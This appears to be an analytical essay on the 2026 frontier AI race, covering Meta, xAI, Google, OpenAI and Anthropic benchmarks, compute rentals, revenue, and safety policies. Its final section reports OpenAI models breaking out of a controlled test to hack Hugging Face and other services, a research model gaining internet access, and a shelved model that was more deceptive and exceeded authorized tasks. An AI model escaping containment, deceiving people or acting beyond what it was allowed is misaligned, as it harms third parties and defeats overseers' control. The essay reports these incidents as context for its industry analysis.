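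Wang told Axios that the models were "competitive with the best models in the world" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Meta's own charts showed them matching or beating OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on memory, coding and agentic tasks.

Given what happened with Llama 4, these charts deserve some suspicion. The memory claim depends on MemoryBench, a test that Meta made and runs. Muse Wonder scored 85.6 on it, about four points more than either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026) points out that Meta's description of the results omits the number of questions. A four-point gap could easily be chance if there were 200 questions, but would almost certainly be real if there were 5,000.

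The first independent results were nearly as good as Meta's own. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above GPT-6 Astra (Chen 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Vals AI, another independent testing company, ranked Wonder first on its cybersecurity tests.

Two weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with a new version, 60% of which uses questions or answers that developers can't see. Anthropic and OpenAI had the five best models, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and Google's best model came next at 50. No Meta model scored above 50, so Muse Wonder Full, which had been two points behind the leader on the old version, was at least eight behind on the new one.

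Tuning to public tests is one possible reason. Moonshot's best model also fell back, from three points behind the leader to twelve, which would fit with makers of open-weight models tuning heavily to known tests. But the new version of the index also changed the subjects tested, and gives half its weight to coding and science. GPT-6 Astra, which is strong in science, moved from five points behind the leader to one. A model could have lost ground in October just because the index included more of the subjects it was bad at.

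Meta had anticipated the first complaint. Its announcement compared its models' results on the kinds of task it had targeted in training with their results on other kinds. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Muse Spark's results would have predicted, and Meta credits the larger model it started from. This comparison is useful, and more developers should publish one like it. But it covers only Meta's new and old models, so Claude or GPT might still generalize better than either.

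Cost is a problem for Wonder too. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the standard Muse Wonder a score of 44 at $6.95 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the same index at $1.27 per task, less than a fifth of Wonder's cost.

So Meta caught up with the level the leaders had reached some months before, and for about two weeks its best model was within two points of first place on a respected index. It has not overtaken them in general ability, but it has passed them on some narrower measures. Besides the banking and cybersecurity tests, Muse Wonder Full leads on GDP.pdf, a knowledge-work test that makes up 5% of the new index. Muse Ember, a small model Meta released in November, matches the score of Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost. When Artificial Analysis compared score with cost later that month, only OpenAI, Anthropic and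 Meta had models that no rival beat on both.

The leaders also kept improving. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, so the standard Muse Wonder was at least 18 points behind both. A company that takes fourteen months to catch up can lose most of its gain in five weeks if the leaders release new models.

Meta has arguably done better with consumers than on benchmarks. Its personal assistant, also called Muse, reached the top of Apple's App Store in September, after what Zuckerberg described as a delay of several months for safety work. OpenAI soon announced a rival product. One investor-friendly reading is that Meta never needed the best model, because it already has more than 3.6 billion daily users and can offer them a good one.

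### xAI's fast start

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people and no existing lab to build on. What it did have was speed in construction. In 2024 it built Colossus, a huge data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, notes that big cloud companies typically take years over such projects, and regards this as a serious competitive advantage. (A REIT is a company that owns property and lives off the rent.)

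xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and it took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In July 2025, Grok 4 reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index, three points ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. On that index, a late entrant had overtaken all its rivals about two years after it started.

OpenAI retook the lead a month later with GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took less than a seventh as much compute to train as xAI's model. xAI had taken the lead by spending heavily on that one model, and it could not do the same every few months.

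SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026. (The unit has since changed its name to SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI, but xAI is still the clearest name for it.) By then xAI's models had slipped a long way, but they recovered over the summer. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives Grok 4.6 a score of 61 in August, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, two points behind the leading Claude model and 23 points above Grok 4.3. Grok 4.6 also cost less than half as much per token as the OpenAI and Anthropic models it was competing with.

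Musk was still unhappy. In the same month, he told the staff of Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), citing The New York Times, says he also briefly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete".

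This is a little strange next to a benchmark report that puts xAI back at the frontier. Musk may have been exaggerating to motivate people. He may also have known that customers weren't choosing Grok, regardless of its benchmark scores, or that rivals had better models they hadn't released.

On 10 November Musk said publicly that the next model, Grok 4.8, would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5, but that Grok 5 could pass Opus 5.5 within months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). A week later Opus 5.5 ranked only fourth on the Intelligence Index. Musk had previously promised Grok 5 for the end of 2025, so his dates are not very reliable.

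He gave one reason for Grok 4.8's slow progress. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) describes how xAI wrote its own systems in C and C++ to replace the standard software it had used to run models and to train them by trial and error. The new systems could make every later model cheaper to train, but building them took up engineers' time in a year when rivals were releasing something new every few weeks.

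### Renting chips to the leaders

In May 2026 xAI agreed to rent Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, to Anthropic. According to Alderson, the deal covered about 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts, with the rent rising to $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed soon afterwards to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, starting in October. That is roughly $5,700 per chip per month for Anthropic and $8,400 for Google, whose price is probably higher because it is getting newer chips.

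Anthropic then ordered more, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once xAI has delivered everything in December. Its stock-market filing puts the possible total at $120.5 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that figure alongside Musk's past insults about the company. Most of the total is not guaranteed, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in January and March 2027, according to Faisal's *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026). At the full monthly rate, no more than about $22 billion of rent is certain from December onward.

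*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's technical explanation for why xAI's main data center was rented to a competitor. Bloomberg reported that xAI had trouble linking the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Signals took too long to travel between them, the network equipment was aging, and the building held several generations of Nvidia chips, which are harder to use together in one training run. xAI's newer sites have a single type of chip. A mixed data center can still serve Claude's users well, because answering millions of separate questions doesn't require every chip to work in sync.

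This makes the 122 days look less impressive. A company building as fast as it can will probably install whatever chips it can get, and some of xAI's speed may have caused it problems later.

Alderson offers other motives. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and wanted revenue to show investors. Google already owned a large stake in SpaceX and stood to gain from a higher share price. Musk was fighting OpenAI in court and may have enjoyed helping its main rival. Demand for Grok was also probably well below what xAI had planned for, so some chips might otherwise have sat idle. Alderson thinks more than one of these motives applied. He estimates that the two original contracts would repay the roughly $40 billion cost of the data centers in about 18 months, before running costs.

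Faisal reports that the AI division's revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter, about 52% of SpaceX's total. Anthropic paid an estimated $5 billion of that in rent, about a third of SpaceX's revenue, and Google had not started paying. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, describes rent from the two companies as more than half of what SpaceX makes, but this seems to confuse their rent with the division's total revenue. Apart from Anthropic's rent, the division, including Grok, brought in about $2.5 billion at most, compared with OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter.

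Chips used for research also earn no rent. If xAI's scientists use 10,000 chips for a month, the company gives up about $57 million at Anthropic's rate. Musk told staff that how much money each chip earned mattered most. ITHome's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), another account of the New York Times report, adds that he made some engineers explain in the group chat every week why they needed their chips. xAI closed its AI companions project in September, and in November it disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. It moved engineers from another project onto Grok's main features.

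So far, these cuts look more like a firm concentrating on fewer things than one giving up. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter, more than twice what the AI division brought in, and in November it announced $74 billion of new data centers in Arizona and Texas. It also still has a lot of compute. If all its customers pay the price per megawatt that Anthropic pays for Colossus 1, the capacity SpaceX rents out comes to a bit under one gigawatt, out of the 2.5 to 3 it hopes to have running by the end of the year. That would leave xAI with 1.5 to 2 gigawatts, compared with the 1.9 OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though this estimate is crude because newer chips may rent for more or less per megawatt.

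In the patent-race models, a follower can't recover the money it has spent, which is part of why falling behind is so discouraging. xAI got much of its money back by renting computing capacity to the leader, Anthropic. That makes entering less risky for the next rich firm, which can expect to rent out its chips if its models fail, at least while chips are scarce. Such deals also help the leader. Anthropic had been limiting customers' usage at busy hours, and it relaxed those limits after the Colossus deal.

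### Meta and xAI on the same tests

The two companies' models appeared on the Intelligence Index at about the same times during the summer of 2026, so they can be compared directly. The figures for July and early August come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). A revision in the second week of August raised most scores by two or three points, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

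| Date in 2026 | Leader | Meta's best model | xAI's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 60 | 51 | 54 |
| 5 August | 61 | 54 | 54 |
| 12 August | 63 | 57 | 61 |
| 2 September | 66 | 62 (61 for the public version) | 61 |

xAI was ahead or level for most of the summer. Meta drew level again only in September, and the model that put it a point in front was not yet on general sale.

Meta is probably ahead of xAI now, but the evidence for a large lead is weaker than the headlines suggest, and one good Grok release could close the gap. On 6 October, in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, Meta's best model scored 58.2% and Grok 4.7 scored 55.0%, both more than ten points behind the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 68.9%. Muse Wonder then raised Meta's standing, while xAI was still working on Grok 4.8. Neither company had a model in the top six on GDPx in November. In October,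 Lambert put xAI in a second tier of frontier labs with Google and was still asking which tier Meta belonged in.

Despite their wealth, Meta and xAI did not reliably rank above poorer firms. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, ahead of both. On the Vals ranking in October, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi was slightly ahead of xAI.

### Testing the explanations

Both Meta and xAI have failed with plenty of **compute**, so a shortage of it can't be the main reason. Meta already had an enormous number of chips when it released Llama 4. xAI used more compute than OpenAI on Grok 4 and held the lead for a month, and it now has so much that it rents some out. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, Meta's lab used 1.6 times as much compute as xAI. On Gan's assumption about compute and pace, this would make Meta about 27% faster, which is a useful advantage.

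The argument is stronger when it is about usable compute. If Bloomberg's account is right, xAI's total included a large site that it couldn't easily use for its biggest training runs, so adding up its chips would overstate the compute readily available for those runs.

**People** explain the timing better, at least for Meta. The company had money and chips in April 2025 but produced a weak model. It then changed its leadership and hired researchers from all three leaders, and within a year it had a strong model. One would expect this if Meta had lacked know-how, since hiring is the quickest way to get it. But Meta also rebuilt its training software in those months, and the rest of the industry's methods became better known, so hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement.

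Meta also lost staff. It cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams in October 2025, and Yann LeCun, who had founded its research lab, left soon afterwards to start a company. The lesson about talent may be that a rich firm can replace people quickly.

xAI lost people at the top as well. Of its twelve founders, six had gone by February 2026. It would be easy to blame the departures for Grok's poor spring, but the recovery in July and August came after them. Either the founders mattered less than one might think, or xAI had already replaced what they knew.

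**Data** was a priority for both companies, judging by what they bought. Meta put $14 billion into a supplier of training examples. SpaceX paid more than four times as much for Cursor, whose users produce a constant record of how programmers work with AI, although it also got a popular product. xAI also extensively revised the worked examples it used to train Grok 4.8. Meta's weakness in April was in agents' work, which depends heavily on practice tasks, but it improved quickly. On the banking test, the public version of Muse Spark rose from 35% in August to 47% in September. xAI has owned Cursor only since August, and its published results don't yet show how the purchase affected Grok.

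**Revenue** is the clearest difference between them. Meta's advertising business can pay for years of mediocre models, and Meta can put even a second-best model in front of billions of people. Its assistant has a free basic version and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and has to justify its spending to new shareholders. Anthropic offers it billions a month for the same chips, so renting them out is sensible even if SpaceX still hopes to win.

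This explains what xAI did with its chips better than the quality of its models. The rentals began in May and Grok's best showing of the year came in August, so renting out Colossus 1 didn't stop xAI from catching up over the summer. The much larger contracts that take full effect in December might make the next attempt harder.

Comparing Meta and xAI can't separate these causes, because the two companies differ in all of them. Their order on the index also changed within a few weeks, so an explanation that seemed to fit in August would have had to account for xAI's success and Meta's slower progress. I would put more weight on what the cases have in common. Each company went from far behind to within a few points of the leader in about two years or less, which shows that a rich late entrant can get that close. Neither has stayed in front on a general measure for much longer than a month.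 People write about Meta and xAI because they got far enough to be interesting, so these two cases can't show how often other rich firms would manage the same.

### The firms that bought in instead

Apple, Microsoft and Amazon had at least as much money as Meta, but they mostly paid for other companies' models. Any count of how rich firms respond to being behind should include them.

Apple has spent the least. In January 2026 it announced that its next generation of models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported a price of about $1 billion a year. Even several times that amount would be a few percent of Meta's capital spending. Apple gets a model close to the frontier, and it can switch to another supplier if Google falls behind.

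Microsoft invested early in OpenAI. It had committed about $13 billion by the time the two companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025, when its stake was worth roughly $135 billion. Few firms that built their own models have had a comparable return. Microsoft also trains its own models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he would lease capacity from SpaceX, so Microsoft may end up renting from one late entrant to serve customers who use another firm's models.

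Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic spends heavily on Amazon's cloud and chips. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier when it came out in December 2026. It is hard to tell whether Amazon tried to overtake the leaders and failed or never tried very hard, because Amazon earns money from Anthropic's success and so has less reason to beat it.

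A company can buy in only as long as the leaders are willing to sell. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models for internal use, as some of their employees want, customers get only what the two companies release, and investors get a share of the profits but not the models. Meta has its own researchers and chips, so it can continue without anyone's permission. For a company that expects advanced AI to determine who survives, that independence could be worth a large part of the $145 billion.

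## How the lead passed between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Since ChatGPT's release, the lead in capability has moved between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, apart from xAI's month at the top of one index in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were both once newcomers chasing an established leader. OpenAI began five years after DeepMind, and Anthropic six years after OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google

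Before 2022, Google had the strongest claim to lead AI research. It bought DeepMind in 2014, and two years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. In 2017, eight Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's chatbots.

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015 that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this email. Musk was more alarmed, and in a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware he feared that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

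OpenAI's founders knew their rivals would outspend them. Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google or Facebook. According to Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Altman also warned that Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, as quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

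These emails came out in 2024, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so each side had reason to pick those that helped its case. But the founders wrote them privately at the time, and both Altman and Musk treated Google as the rival to beat.

Microsoft, one of Google's competitors, invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later. OpenAI used Google's published design to train larger and larger language models. The most famous was GPT-3, released in 2020, but it was still a niche product. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its revenue at tens of millions of dollars a year at most. Google meanwhile kept up in research, and in April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model that beat GPT-3 on most standard tests.

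### ChatGPT and Google's slow reply

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". By one estimate, 100 million people used it in January. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion during 2023, more than ten times what GPT-3 had brought in.

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had shown to the public in May 2021 but let hardly anyone use. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the engineers who built it, left that year after failing to get it released, and started a chatbot company. So Google had the technology and more than enough chips for a chatbot product, but had not decided to make one.

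Google's executives told staff in December 2022 that a company of its size had more to lose than a startup if a chatbot made things up. Google probably had a financial reason too. It earns most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for them. This is the replacement effect that Arrow described, although outsiders can't tell how much it influenced the decision.

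Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab, which had been developing large models separately. Google released the first Gemini model in December, but Anthropic was the first to pass GPT-4, early in 2024.

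Slow decisions in a large organization explain most of this, although the Bard mistake suggests that Google's worries were reasonable. Anthropic had also trained a chatbot by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI was the firm most willing to let the public try its technology that autumn, though that technology wasn't clearly the best.

### Google's recovery and OpenAI's "code red"

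Google took about three years to regain the lead, even though it already had its own chips, a very profitable search business and several products with more than a billion users each. The main change after 2023 was that one lab built one family of models, which the rest of the company put into its products. On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which went to the top of most rankings.

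Two weeks later, on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He told them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. The company postponed work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, a feature that prepares a daily briefing. Google's managers had declared a code red over ChatGPT in December 2022.

The memo implies that OpenAI thought it had neglected its main product. That autumn it had launched a video app and a web browser. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. That is far too short a time to train such a model, so GPT-5.2 must have been nearly ready when Altman wrote the memo. The code red is therefore better evidence of what worried OpenAI than of how quickly a leader can recover.

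OpenAI had reason to worry about users, even though ChatGPT still had far more than Gemini. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, gives these figures for Gemini:

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the Gemini app | About 400 million (May) | 750 million (February) | 1 billion (announced 11 August) |
| Gemini's share of visits to AI chatbot websites | 13.6% (October) | About 27.8% (May) | 24.2% (October) |

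ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistant apps fell to 46.4% by the end of May, its first time below half. But Gemini's share of web visits then fell, while ChatGPT's recovered slightly. In early November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In October, ChatGPT had 55.7% of visits to chatbot websites, more than twice Gemini's share.

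The code red also came at an awkward time for OpenAI's finances. In the spring Axios reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and revenue. Its finance chief had privately asked whether the company could pay for future compute if revenue didn't grow faster.

Google's new lead in capability was brief. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved ahead on 5 February 2026, Google retook first place two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed Gemini in April. By late November, Google was third or lower on the main rankings.

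### How Anthropic passed OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. They already knew how to build a large language model because they had worked on GPT-3. A company starting from nothing would have needed years to learn this or a lot of money to hire people who knew it.

By the time Anthropic released its first chatbot, in March 2023, ChatGPT was a household name. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses rather than consumers, and businesses now provide about 85% of its revenue, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Its best product for them turned out to be AI for programming.

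OpenAI had entered the coding market first. Its Codex model powered GitHub Copilot, a popular programming assistant, from 2021. But in March 2023 OpenAI closed developers' access to Codex and pointed them to its general chat models. It didn't release another dedicated coding product for about two years. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software by itself, in February 2025. In You and Bye's view, coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 late that year, much as chatbots had with ChatGPT.

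The table shows each company's revenue run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Most of OpenAI's figures come from You and Bye, either directly or by subtracting Anthropic's share from a combined total. The early Anthropic figures come from InterCapital and the last from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
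|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2023 | At least $1 billion | $0.09 billion |
| End of 2024 | Less than $6.5 billion | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | About $21 billion | $9 billion |
| Summer 2026 | Over $40 billion (late August) | $65 billion (end of July) |
| Autumn 2026 | About $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |

Anthropic had hoped to reach $30 billion by the end of 2026 and did so eight months early. In the second quarter, its revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).

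Some of this lead could come from accounting. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud marketplace, the cloud company keeps a fee. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue for those months. If the same fraction of its third-quarter revenue went on fees, subtracting them would leave about $14 billion. OpenAI's revenue for that quarter was $10 billion, so Anthropic was probably ahead with or without the fees.

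The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a test based on real software projects, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It put Claude Code's share of the market for business coding tools at 54%. Anthropic's lead in coding seems to have narrowed. OpenAI's new version of Codex was catching up by late April, and by the autumn Anthropic was only slightly ahead in software engineering on Epoch AI's index.

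Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its revenue rose by about 45% in the third quarter, after reaching roughly two and a half times its first-quarter level in the second. The second-quarter estimate is based on the $16.3 billion that *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives for the first half. Mowshowitz blames the models, saying that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that some businesses objected to how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Since the summer, Anthropic's run rate has stayed at about 1.6 times OpenAI's.

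Anthropic's rise fits several of the usual explanations. Experienced staff left the leader, coding agents opened a new technical direction, and OpenAI had neglected an early product in that market. A shortage of compute at OpenAI does not explain it, because Anthropic almost certainly had much less in 2025.

### Whose money it was

Google funded its comeback itself, while Anthropic relied on outside investors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the time of the sale.

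Both companies supply Anthropic with chips and sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. That is several times what either company invested. The cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, handled about 44% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

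OpenAI overtook Google with funding from Microsoft, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI with funding from Google and Amazon. Funding a smaller challenger may be a better bet for a rich company than entering late itself. At the offer price, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were worth about $260 billion more than they had cost, and neither company had to win the race to make that gain.

Anthropic's reliance on cloud companies for computing power leaves it in a weaker position than its revenue suggests. It warns in its prospectus that these companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of other AI developers they have invested in. Anthropic has tried to spread the risk by buying from several suppliers, including SpaceX. Google doesn't have this problem with Gemini because it supplies its own computing power.

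### A forecast from January 2026

In about January 2026, a former Google forecaster predicted which company would have the best AI at the end of the year. The forecast, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, ranks five companies from first to fifth on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of their own research. Google had the best average rank, at 2.0, followed by Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8. The forecaster still picked Anthropic, arguing that talent and automated research mattered most, and put Google and OpenAI roughly level in second place.

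This was a good forecast, though the result was closer than the pick suggests. In late November, the main rankings differed on whether Anthropic or OpenAI had the best model. Google was further behind than FutureSearch expected. The simple average would have pointed to the wrong company.

FutureSearch was less accurate about compute. It ranked xAI second, OpenAI fourth and Anthropic last, whereas Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI first, Google second, Anthropic third and xAI last. Using Epoch AI's ranks instead gives Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same average of exactly 2.2. Anthropic's rivals therefore seem to have been less of a match for FutureSearch's description of them as better equipped, which weakens the case that talent was the deciding factor. One correct pick among three close competitors is also weak evidence.

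### How long each kind of lead has lasted

The three kinds of lead changed hands at different times. The capability column below is based on Epoch AI's index and includes only models that the public could use.

| | Capability | Chatbot users | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late November 2025 | Google | OpenAI | OpenAI |
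| Mid-February 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late April 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic about to pass OpenAI |
| Late November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI level | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The first firm to reach a new level of capability has never stayed ahead for more than about a year, and usually for much less. OpenAI led in revenue for about three years. It has led in users for four years, which is longer than one would expect from Suarez and Lanzolla's rule that pioneers in fast-changing markets gain only a brief advantage.

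Ordinary users probably stay with ChatGPT because it is already on their phones and a slightly better model makes little difference to most of the answers they get. Businesses that pay for AI programming tools notice the difference, and can often switch models by changing a setting.

The lasting lead has so far been worth less money than the shorter-lived ones. Even if all of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 had come from ChatGPT's weekly users, it would have amounted to only about three dollars a month per user. Anthropic earned more from far fewer customers.

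OpenAI's lead in users also depends on counting only people who open a chatbot. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions inside its search engine, has passed a billion monthly users too. The Gemini app's figures leave out those users, as well as people who use Gemini in Gmail and Google Docs. Google may already reach more people with AI than OpenAI does, mostly through products those people were using before ChatGPT existed.

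## What companies did about safety, and the dispute over slowing down

When first place can change hands within weeks, a company that delays a model to test it may lose the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their main safety policies to take rivals' actions into account.

### Policies that mention rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

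OpenAI attached several conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would announce any adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

The clause is based on marginal risk, the extra harm that one more model makes possible beyond what people can already do. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, blocking it in ChatGPT prevents less harm. This is reasonable if the two models are about equally capable and equally easy to use, but OpenAI decides for itself whether they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks from AI.

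Two companies with this clause couldn't lower each other's standards very far, because each promises to stay more careful than the other. A third company that makes no such promise could lower them much further. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 90 out of 100, and a new rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 40. OpenAI could go as low as 41 if it judged that overall risk would barely change. A careless late entrant could therefore lower the leaders' standards without taking the lead.

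Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that the company also blamed a lack of regulation.

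Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy includes a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. These should make it easier for outsiders to see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in the July version. TIME reported in February that Anthropic had promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise to delay resembles a result in some of the AI-race models, that only a clear leader can lower the risk by waiting. But the promise is weaker in a close race, and in late November 2026 Anthropic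 and OpenAI were so close that each could plausibly deny being the leader.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant quotes an earlier explanation of such policies, which says developers "will delay AI deployment and/or development" if needed. The participant concedes that this doesn't explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but finds it odd to read the statement as depending on what rivals do.

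These two policies are the clearest evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because both companies refer to competition themselves. They are weaker evidence about safety investment. A company can drop a promise to pause and still spend more on safety, and it can blame its rivals for a decision it would have made anyway.

### Models the companies held back

The companies' actions in 2026 look better than what they wrote. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, were still on hold in mid-August, though smaller ones continued.

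OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said in November that this pause had covered training and evaluation of its most capable models.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

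*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also slowed down, pushing back its release schedule and delaying its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. The top score on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by a little over two points every six weeks, so a delay of that length could easily decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI leads.

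Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta, one of the followers, had delayed its assistant, Muse, over safety and security concerns, in a post quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how much of that delay Meta needed anyway to finish the product.

OpenAI's decisions do not easily fit the simplest model of a race to the bottom, in which a company close to the leader takes almost no precautions. OpenAI trailed Anthropic by a few points when it stopped training in August, and it shelved a finished model a few weeks later.

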